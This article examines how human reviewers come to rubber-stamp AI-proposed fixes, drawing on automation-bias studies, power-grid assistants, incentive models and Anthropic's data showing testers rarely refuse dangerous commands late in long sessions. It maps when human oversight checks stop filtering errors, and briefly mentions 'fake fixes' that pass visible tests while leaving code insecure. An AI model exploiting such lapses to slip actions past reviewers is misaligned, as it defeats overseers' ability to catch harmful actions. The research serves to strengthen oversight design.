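# Rubber-stamping of AI-proposed fixes and the effect of persuasive presentation on human decisions

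## Proposed fixes, human approval and how to recognise rubber-stamping

A remedial action suggestion is a machine's proposal for correcting a detected fault, such as a patch for a software bug, the lockout of an account that an intruder seems to control, or a change in how current is routed through a power grid. In many organisations, the proposal takes effect only after a human reviewer approves it; the reviewer can also alter or refuse it. Rubber-stamping means approving suggestions at nearly the same rate whether they are right or wrong. A reviewer who does this may be busy and conscientious, but the approval step no longer stops bad fixes.

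Lawmakers rely on human approval. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) derives from the EU's AI Act a duty to keep human oversight over AI used in running power grids, which are critical infrastructure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, take effective oversight to mean oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system, and they treat the overseer's job as detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs. On that reading, having a human approver does little to show that oversight is effective.

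Researchers have rarely run experiments on how people approve repairs. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as simulated flying, prescribing, reading mammograms and solving word puzzles, and it applies to repairs only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

### The parts of a suggestion

A complete suggestion has five parts. The diagnosis identifies the fault, such as a power line that will overload within the hour. The proposed action is the repair. The rationale is the text the system gives to support the repair, and it does not necessarily describe how the system chose that repair. The predicted effect is a forecast of conditions after the repair, which for a power grid comes from simulating the currents. The approval control is whatever the reviewer presses, types or selects to allow the action.

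These parts can fail separately. A correct diagnosis may come with a harmful action, and a fluent rationale may accompany either. A reviewer also needs separate time and effort to check whether each part is right. Persuasive presentation refers to features of a suggestion that raise acceptance without making the suggestion more likely to be right. These features can enter through any of the five parts, including the approval control.

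Engineers at RTE, the French grid operator, describe a similar structure in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020). They propose that each task on an operator's screen should show the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it and the context needed to understand its cause. It should then list the available actions with their expected effectiveness, and the system should record the decision. Their list includes the remaining time as a separate item, which matters a good deal for repairs.

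*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared different degrees of automation in a process-control task. In the experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. One group worked by hand. A second received an automatic diagnosis, and a third received the diagnosis plus a list of necessary actions. For the fourth, the aid carried out the entire repair once the participant confirmed it, so only this group was approving fixes in the strict sense. Participants with an aid could check its diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, flows or past readings. A check took two to four displays in most cases, and each display stayed visible for ten seconds after a click.

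The aids improved performance and lowered workload, but participants followed every kind of aid without enough checking, including the kind that proposed no action. In an earlier flight-simulation study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, pilots facing ice on the wings or tail received either information about the icing or that information plus a recommended response. Both aids helped when they were accurate and left pilots worse off than no aid when they were not, but inaccurate aids did more harm when they included a recommendation. Whether a proposed action makes a wrong diagnosis more dangerous therefore seems to depend on the task.

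### A power-grid assistant at work

The power grid is an unusually clear example because engineers have described the whole process from fault to repair. Transmission lines can carry only so much current before they overheat. A line that exceeds its limit may disconnect automatically, which shifts its load to other lines and can set off a cascade of failures that ends in a blackout. Operators can relieve a congested line by redispatching, which means ordering some power stations to produce more and others less, but this is expensive and often raises emissions. They can also change the grid's topology by switching connections inside substations, which reroutes the current at little cost. But the number of possible configurations is enormous, and according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), operators seldom use this method because good configurations are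 hard to find.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype assistant for this search. Its core is a program that learned by trial and error on a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. When a monitoring component predicts that a line will exceed its thermal limit, the program searches for single switching actions, or sequences of them, that would relieve the line. The operator then sees a ranked list of candidates, along with safety checks such as whether the grid would survive the loss of any one further component. The operator tests candidates in a simulation and confirms one. The system then applies it and sends the new state of the grid to the monitoring component and the operator's screen.

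The search takes less than three seconds. People have between a few minutes and several hours to act, so almost all of that time is left for human evaluation.

The program selects actions by simulating a forecast of the day ahead. If the operator then checks the winning candidate with the same simulator and forecast, agreement between the two adds little, because an error in the forecast affects both. Fuxjäger and colleagues examined how much this could matter by running switching plans made for one forecast against four altered futures. Two had all wind generation 10% higher or lower, and two had a 25% shift between the east and west of the grid. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share did considerably worse than no action at all, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. They suggest building such robustness tests into the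 assistant, which would give the reviewer evidence that the original search had not used.

GridOptions, a related tool that the transmission operator TenneT has introduced in a working control room, recommends measures against congestion up to 24 hours ahead. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, it has shown that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10–20%. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, explain that it gives operators several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject, and that the operators carry out the actions themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and unwarranted refusal. Their expectation is reasonable, but they base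 it on the tool's design and do not measure the effect.

More recent systems check proposed fixes automatically before a person reviews them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which puts a remedial action through a separate validation agent and trial runs in an isolated environment, with the ability to roll back, before accepting it. Such checks should reduce the number of wrong suggestions that reach a person, but those that remain will have passed an automatic check, and there is no reason to expect them to be easy to spot.

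### How a fix differs from other advice

A reviewer who refuses a repair leaves a fault in place, whereas someone who ignores a film recommendation loses little. Refusal is therefore not the safe default that it is in many other approval procedures. On the simulated days with congestion that Fuxjäger and colleagues tested, combining switching with redispatching left less than half a percent of the overload that would have built up without intervention. Real operators who refuse a proposal can still use remedies of their own, but they must find them under time pressure.

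Time pressure makes the choice harder, because waiting often brings better information. Marot and colleagues describe an operator who sees two predicted incidents at 7:00 in the morning. The first may occur in one area of the grid around 9:00, and three corrective actions are available. The second may occur in another area around 8:30, and the only remedy is preventive, so the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use it. By 8:00 a new simulation shows that the first problem has disappeared, so waiting was the best choice there. In the second area the operator could not wait and had to act on a forecast that might have been just as wrong.

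Some repairs are also hard to undo. Switching is relatively easy to undo, since the prototype returns the grid to its standard layout when conditions are safe. But starting a power station can take hours, and reversing a switch does not undo a blackout it has caused. Reviewers should therefore consider whether the consequences of a fix can be undone, as well as whether the action can be reversed.

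Finally, the reviewer learns whether the repair was right only after approving it, if at all. In the life-support simulation, a repair took 60 seconds, during which the participant controlled the affected subsystem by hand. The warning light then turned green, or stayed red if the repair was wrong. Grid operators rarely get such clear feedback. Marot and colleagues report a common complaint that the consequences of grid operations are poorly monitored, which deprives operators of material to learn from. When an operator approves a preventive repair and no overload follows, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the repair worked or the forecast was wrong, so a reviewer can approve unnecessary repairs for years and all of them will seem to have worked.

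### Automation bias, complacency and aversion

Psychologists began to study these failures in aviation, where manufacturers had automated more and more of the cockpit to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka saw a pattern in people working with automated aids and called it automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition from Mosier's group, which treats automation bias as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant searching and thinking. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

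*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, tracking a target, watching gauges and reporting when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this half that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

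The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid's help on ordinary events more than made up for the new errors. Approving the aid on the basis of this average would be right for many tasks, but it is less clearly right for repairs, where a single wrong action can outweigh many good ones.

A reviewer who approves a wrong fix makes an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when the monitoring component fails to detect a fault, no suggestion appears, and the reviewer, used to being alerted, does not look for faults. Errors of omission are harder to see, and they do not appear in approval logs.

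Medical researchers later found the same two errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system with correct, incorrect or no computer support. In the simplest scenarios, correct support reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3%, incorrect support increased them by 33.3%, and students accepted false alerts at a rate of 65.8%. Experience offers some protection, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were staged, with 12 of 40 wrong after an opening run of correct ones. A deployed product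 might well err less often.

Complacency is an older concept related to automation bias. It comes from research on people who supervise automatic processes, and it means monitoring and checking the automation too little. Manzey and colleagues argue that the two overlap. Some people follow a wrong recommendation because they never opened the displays that would have exposed it, which is effectively complacency. Others look at the contradicting evidence and discount it, which is bias in the stricter sense. People may also open the right display but fail to take in what it shows. In earlier studies with the same life-support task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly. A log of which displays a reviewer opened would identify people who never opened the relevant ones, but not those who opened them and failed to take in the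 information.

Automation bias leads to over-reliance, in which people accept wrong suggestions. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because a machine produced it, even when following it would give better results. People may show it especially after they have seen the machine make a mistake, and it leads to under-reliance, in which they refuse correct suggestions. For grid operators, Marot and colleagues worry mainly about over-reliance, because persuasive recommendations could lead staff to depend on the system and gradually lose the expertise they would need when it fails.

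Alberdi (2009) objects that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a cause. If people accept wrong advice because they rely on it too much, training them to rely on it less looks like the remedy, but several mechanisms can produce the same error. Skitka's data give the objection some support. Her participants underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. It therefore seems best to use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" only to describe what reviewers accept and refuse, without implying why.

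### Measuring whether review filters anything

Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *r* the rate at which a reviewer accepts right suggestions, and *w* the rate at which the same reviewer accepts wrong ones. Then

approval rate = (1 − *e*) · *r* + *e* · *w*

discrimination = *r* − *w*

A reviewer is rubber-stamping when their discrimination is close to zero, meaning they approve wrong fixes about as often as correct ones. The overall approval rate combines the approval rates for correct fixes (*r*) and wrong fixes (*w*), and when wrong fixes are rare, it is almost equal to *r*.

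Suppose a system proposes 1,000 fixes and 20 of them are wrong, so *e* is 2%. A perfect reviewer approves only the 980 correct fixes, an approval rate of 98%. A reviewer who approves 97% of fixes at random lets through about 19 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects about 29 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong suggestions approved (of 20) | Right suggestions refused (of 980) | Discrimination |
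|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 0 | 0 | 100 points |
| Approves everything | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 points |
| Approves 97% at random | 97% | about 19 | about 29 | 0 points |
| Careful but fallible | 96% | 5 | 25 | 72 points |

If a reviewer approves 97% of 1,000 suggestions, 20 of which are wrong, the 30 refusals could include all of the wrong suggestions or none of them. The approval rate alone therefore does not show how good the review was. It becomes informative only if someone knows *e*, the share of suggestions that are wrong, and the rate exceeds 1 − *e*. For example, a reviewer who approves 99% of these suggestions must have passed at least 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Refusals do not show that the reviewer was paying attention either. If a reviewer refuses right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, so that discrimination is zero, the share of wrong suggestions among the approved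 ones is still *e*, however many the reviewer refuses.

Skitka's flight experiment shows how an approval rate can hide how often people accept wrong advice. The aid gave 94 instructions, 88 right and six wrong, so a perfect participant would have followed 93.6% of them. If correct responses to the 88 count as acceptances, the average participant followed 92.5%, about one point less. But participants accepted 94% of the right instructions and 65% of the wrong ones. That 29-point difference is better than a rubber stamp would achieve, but it shows far less discrimination than the overall approval rate might suggest.

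A related measure from signal detection theory is d′ = Z(*r*) − Z(*w*), where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as a distance in standard deviations, with zero meaning that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. The theory separates this ability from a person's general readiness to say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this distinction to AI advice and concludes that a tendency to accept is not in itself a fault. Accepting more advice improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do harm when the person is more accurate. A high acceptance rate may therefore be sensible policy, provided that nobody then counts the reviewer as an independent safeguard.

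AI recommendations can make people readier to say yes without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations that the experimenters had prepared with GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d′. But those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they answered yes, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone. Participants were judging whether the theme was present, not whether to accept the AI's advice, so the experiment does not measure rubber-stamping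 directly. It does show that an overall score can miss a change in the kind of mistake people make. This matters a great deal for repairs, where a mistake can be a needless intervention or a neglected fault. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but this is a strong conclusion to draw from lay participants who differed only in their knowledge of the task.

In practice, *w* is the hard quantity to estimate. If a reviewer sees only 20 wrong suggestions and accepts half of them, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The estimate becomes less precise as the system improves, because there are fewer wrong suggestions to measure. At an error rate of 0.2%, 1,000 suggestions contain two wrong ones, unless someone adds wrong suggestions on purpose (seeded errors). Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the resulting dilemma for regulators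 in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. Regulators can choose simple checklists that may be ineffective or empirical tests that take considerable resources. Such tests are harder to run for repairs than for mammograms, because a test mammogram comes with a known answer, whereas showing that a repair was wrong requires working out what would have happened without it.

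## Why reviewers stop checking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, a permission prompt shows the developer each command to approve or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% could still reflect sound judgement, since Anthropic thinks most of the commands are probably safe, and a user may reject a faultless plan because they want something else. But users can also compare a plan with what they wanted, because it describes the work in ordinary language. To judge a command, they have to work out what it will do, and Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

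Anthropic also measured how often people accept a bad command, in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users do, they refused dangerous commands at a rate about 11 percentage points higher than harmless ones overall, but only about 2 points higher late in a session, which is very close to rubber-stamping.

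Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may include a larger share of people who click quickly. Even so, the testers caught 13.6% of commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, which is low enough to need an explanation.

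### Fading attention and rare errors

One cause is fading attention. The drop from 17% to 5% fits this explanation, since the later testers had already approved a long run of harmless commands. Attention may also fade over months. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computers for attacks. One manager expected staff to get used to language models in daily life, find that they also work well in security, and skip a review because that is easier. They would then do so "again and again", until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

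When errors are rare, even a well-rested reviewer seldom finds one. If 1% of suggestions are wrong and a check finds 80% of the faults, a reviewer must carry out 125 checks on average to catch one bad fix, and the other 124 change nothing. Rare errors also make it hard to learn how reliable the system is. At the same error rate, a reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing no wrong suggestions in the first hundred, and could easily conclude that the system doesn't make mistakes. A reviewer who then stops checking may not notice later mistakes.

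Reviewers therefore act on the error rate they believe in, which may be far from the true one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents an economic model in which workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability affect how hard they work, and so whether a better AI improves the joint result. But correcting those beliefs may not be enough. Skitka's participants underestimated their flight aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

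### When a check pays for the reviewer

The remaining causes are the cost of checking and the fact that much of the loss from a bad fix falls on someone else. A simple rule combines them with the error rate. A reviewer gains from checking a suggestion only if

*e* · *p* · *L* > *c*

where *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, *p* is the chance that a check finds the fault in a wrong one, *L* is what the reviewer personally loses if a wrong suggestion takes effect, and *c* is the checking cost. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

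Suppose a check takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time and effort and finds 80% of faults, and approving a bad fix does the reviewer $100 worth of harm, perhaps through lost standing and extra work. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of $4, so it is worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it prevents a loss of only $0.80, and the reviewer does better by approving without looking. But the organisation may lose $10,000 from the same bad fix, for example because customers' data leaks, so even at 1% a check saves the organisation $80 on average.

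| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Checks needed to catch one fault | Average loss prevented per check, reviewer | Average loss prevented per check, organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | $4.00 | $400 |
| 1% | 125 | $0.80 | $80 |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | $0.08 | $8 |

With these numbers, the reviewer no longer benefits from checking once the error rate falls below 2.5%, but the organisation would want checks to continue until the rate falls below 0.025%. Between those two rates, a self-interested reviewer will stop checking even though the organisation still needs the checks.

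The rule treats a check as all or nothing, although most reviewers can glance at a suggestion, read it properly or test it. It also leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads someone to reject a good repair. *L* can include pride in doing a job well, but few people could put a number on that. The rule shows when checking would be worthwhile, but it doesn't describe what goes through a reviewer's mind.

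In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point either turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. It helps explain this that each prompt interrupts the work and gives the user little in return if almost every command is safe. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher at the Wharton business school, concludes in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the example, a reviewer facing a 1% error rate would start checking again if a check cost less than $0.80.

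### Why better AI makes vigilance more expensive

An employer could pay reviewers to check carefully. Cachon and his Wharton colleague Hamsa Bastani studied this option in 2025 and found what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, employers must pay sharply more to keep people checking consistently as the AI becomes more reliable.

An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer has checked, and so has to pay for results. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for every correct result. If the error rate is *e* and a check finds a fault with probability *p*, checking raises the probability of a correct result from 1 − *e* to 1 − *e*(1 − *p*), an increase of *e* · *p*. A reviewer with no other stake in the outcome will check only if the bonus is larger than *c* / (*e* · *p*), where *c* is the cost of checking. Halving the error rate therefore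 doubles the bonus required. With a checking cost of $2 and an 80% chance of finding a fault, the bonus must exceed $50 at an error rate of 5%, $250 at 1% and $2,500 at 0.1%.

The employer also pays this bonus on nearly every suggestion, because most would have been right without a check. With 1,000 suggestions and an error rate of 1%, checks would catch eight of the ten bad fixes and save the organisation $80,000, while taking only $2,000 worth of the reviewers' time and effort. But bonuses of $250 each would come to about $250,000, so the organisation does better without review. At an error rate of 5%, bonuses of $50 each would cost about $50,000 and prevent $400,000 in losses, so review is worth paying for.

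If the AI's error rate in this example falls from 5% to 1%, the number of bad fixes that take effect doesn't change. At 5%, paid reviewers catch 40 of the 50 wrong suggestions and miss ten. At 1%, nobody checks and all ten wrong suggestions go through. The organisation still gains because it no longer pays the bonuses, but the people harmed by bad fixes are no safer.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay is proportional to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. More elaborate schemes might slow this growth, but no scheme that depends only on accuracy can stop it. The proof covers random spot checks and schemes that compare one reviewer's answers with another's. They propose planting wrong suggestions and paying reviewers for catching them, so that the reward depends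 on how many the employer plants.

Their model assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. In the example, a fine of $250 for each missed fault would give reviewers the same incentive as the bonus, without the employer having to pay out $250,000. The paradox therefore depends partly on who can bear the risk. Few employees would accept a fine that grows without limit as errors become rarer, especially since careful checks still miss some faults.

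According to Knowledge at Wharton, it could be rational for a firm in this position to delay or limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans found something similar in an earlier model, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where an organisation that wants human effort invests less in making its AI reliable.

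Bastani and Cachon also see a benefit in AI that fails predictably. Suppose all ten wrong suggestions in the thousand fall within a recognisable group of 100, such as patches to one old part of the software. The error rate in that group is 10%, so for a reviewer with $100 at stake, each check there costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $8. The reviewer can approve the other 900 unchecked because none of them are wrong.

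Over-reliance would not matter if AI models never made errors, as one security engineer told Thurner and colleagues. But the economic models describe systems whose errors are rare but still expensive. For those systems, some practitioners' hope that better AI models will make the problem disappear could be misleading.

### Sudden switches from doing the work to trusting the AI

So far the reviewer could only check or not check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of doing the task by hand. In the model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying its output. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The model assumes that workers are rational and that their institution judges only the outcome.

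The worker's gain from verification has the same form as the checking rule, *e* · *p* · *L* − *c*, but Huang and colleagues break down the loss term:

*L* = (*b* + *l*) · *h* − *C*

Here *b* is the worker's reward for success, *l* is the penalty for failure, *h* is the worker's chance of getting the task right when redoing it, and *C* is the cost of redoing it. Finding an error is worth little to someone who can't correct it or would find it hard to correct. For example, a grid operator who finds a flaw in a proposed switching plan still has an overloaded line and must find another remedy. An operator with no alternative may gain little from discovering that the proposal is bad, even if the penalty for a bad fix is severe.

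In the basic model, the benefit of delegating is the same for every task of a given kind, so a worker does best to delegate all of them or none. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can therefore switch the worker abruptly from manual work to delegation. Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors verify what they delegate, while those who are poor at it pass the output on unchecked. When Huang and colleagues change the model so that partial delegation can be worthwhile, the transition becomes smoother but the overall pattern remains.

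In their illustrative example, the worker's interest can conflict with the institution's. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. By handing the task over unchecked, the worker loses an average of 1.4 units through lower accuracy but saves the effort of doing it. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors will therefore hand the task over if doing it takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The institution loses an average of 2.6 units through lower accuracy and recovers only 30% of the effort saved, at most 1.5 units, so it is worse off on average however much effort the worker saves.

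A better AI can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by handing the task over. Workers for whom the task takes between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort stop doing it themselves, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though they have no bias or mistaken beliefs. Huang and colleagues find that false beliefs can add to the problem, because workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more.

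Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases to show how real data could be used in the model. The clinician alone got all 14 diagnoses right in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI in 39.5%. The clinician's time per case fell by about a third with AI. From these figures, they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The results are consistent with a worker saving time but losing accuracy, although the AI alone and the clinician with AI differed by only one case. Huang and colleagues rightly present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of their theory.

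### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a Harvard working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job applications for the applicants' mathematical ability, which was hard to judge from a résumé. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI that was right either 75% or 85% of the time, and were told its accuracy. According to the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI.

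Collins shows that the evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is thin. By his reading of the results in Dell'Acqua's paper, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, a negligible difference between the two AI groups. The clear disadvantage for the better AI appeared in a different measure, which used recruiters' ratings of their own confidence from 1 to 5. The study's advance plan had highlighted this measure of decision quality, but the result only just reached statistical significance, and only after Dell'Acqua added further controls.

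Collins also points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that it performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have changed the recruiters' behaviour even if the figures had no effect. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

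The accuracy figures also cast doubt on the claim that recruiters followed the AI blindly. Anyone who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored about 85%. The recruiters scored nearly 11 points less, so they must have rejected many good recommendations. They seem to have made less effort and still overruled the AI too often. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) similarly found that people made less effort when the AI was confident and also gave AI predictions too little weight.

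People therefore disagree about what employers should conclude from the experiment. Harvard's D3, a research institute that writes for business leaders, wants firms to design work that keeps employees "wide awake at the wheel". Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks such as this one, because the better AI did best without them. The experiment gives Collins's view more support, but only where all mistakes are about equally harmful. A reviewer of repairs who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the rare fix that would cause a disaster, but the experiment did not measure whether reviewers do this.

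### Adopting an answer instead of working one out

In the economic models, unchecked approval is a sensible way to save effort. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe a less deliberate process they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing their own. They distinguish this from handing a limited task to a tool, such as using a calculator.

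Three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, used questions from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles suggest an obvious answer that is wrong. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

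The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for correct answers and feedback after each answer. Both changes affected how well people did overall, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy. Payment and feedback may have weakened this effect somewhat. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, while those who scored higher on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

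These puzzles need only a little arithmetic, so checking an answer takes far less effort than checking a software patch. So many people still accepted wrong answers that making checks easier may not be enough. But surrender can be a good policy. A news report, *research finds ai users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to llms* (2026), notes that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and quotes Shaw and Nave's view that surrender "is not inherently irrational". Based on the first experiment's figures, access to the chatbot raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time, provided the gains and losses stay the same size. Most AI systems used at work are right far more often than that.

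A reviewer who can't tell whether a fix is right can admit it and ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less likely to admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so its accuracy could not justify following its advice.

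In some conditions, participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared AI answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| Prepared answers, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
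| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Prepared answers, with any stakes repeated at each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Across the experiments that measured accuracy, participants with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions with AI that they would have got right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

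Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants who could request advice did so less often, and those with AI gave more correct answers. But participants with AI were still far less willing to decline to answer than those without it. In the first experiment with payments, the results imply an average loss of about six cents per question with AI and one cent without it, while someone who always declined would have lost nothing.

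Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one kind of question and an AI that was nearly always wrong. They don't know whether people would decline to answer as rarely if the advice were usually right, as it normally is for a reviewer. Film trivia also gives people little reason to worry about mistakes. The last experiment is probably the most relevant to review, because a reviewer usually sees the AI's proposal without asking for it. Participants in that experiment also almost stopped saying "I don't know".

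### Evidence from people who repair systems

There is very little research on people working on actual fixes. In the pilot study *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), eight PhD students tried to repair security flaws in Python programs. Each student had 20 minutes per program and worked on two by hand and two with help from gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model. They could run a set of visible functional tests as often as they liked. After they submitted a patch, hidden tests checked whether it removed the flaw or was a "fake fix", which passes the visible tests but leaves the program insecure.

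With AI, the students produced secure patches in 8 of 16 attempts (50%), compared with 7 of 16 (44%) by hand. They submitted no fake fixes with AI and two without it. Biolo and colleagues had expected AI to produce more fake fixes, but there were too few attempts to tell whether it does. The students also said they knew little about the underlying systems and trusted the AI's output with little verification, but this didn't make their patches measurably worse. With only eight students, these results are only indicative. The students were also asking an assistant for help as they worked, which differs from approving a finished proposal.

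Some of them noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass. A reviewer who relies on such tests can check a fix with little effort but may miss the fault, so both *p* and *c* are low. Biolo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers manipulated ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way of scrambling data. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame over-reliance among the 76 participants.

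Thurner and colleagues interviewed more experienced people, from analysts to heads of security, in 17 organisations. They rated five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. These answers are perceptions rather than measurements, and the researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves. People may also overstate how carefully they check, so admissions of not checking are more informative than claims of checking.

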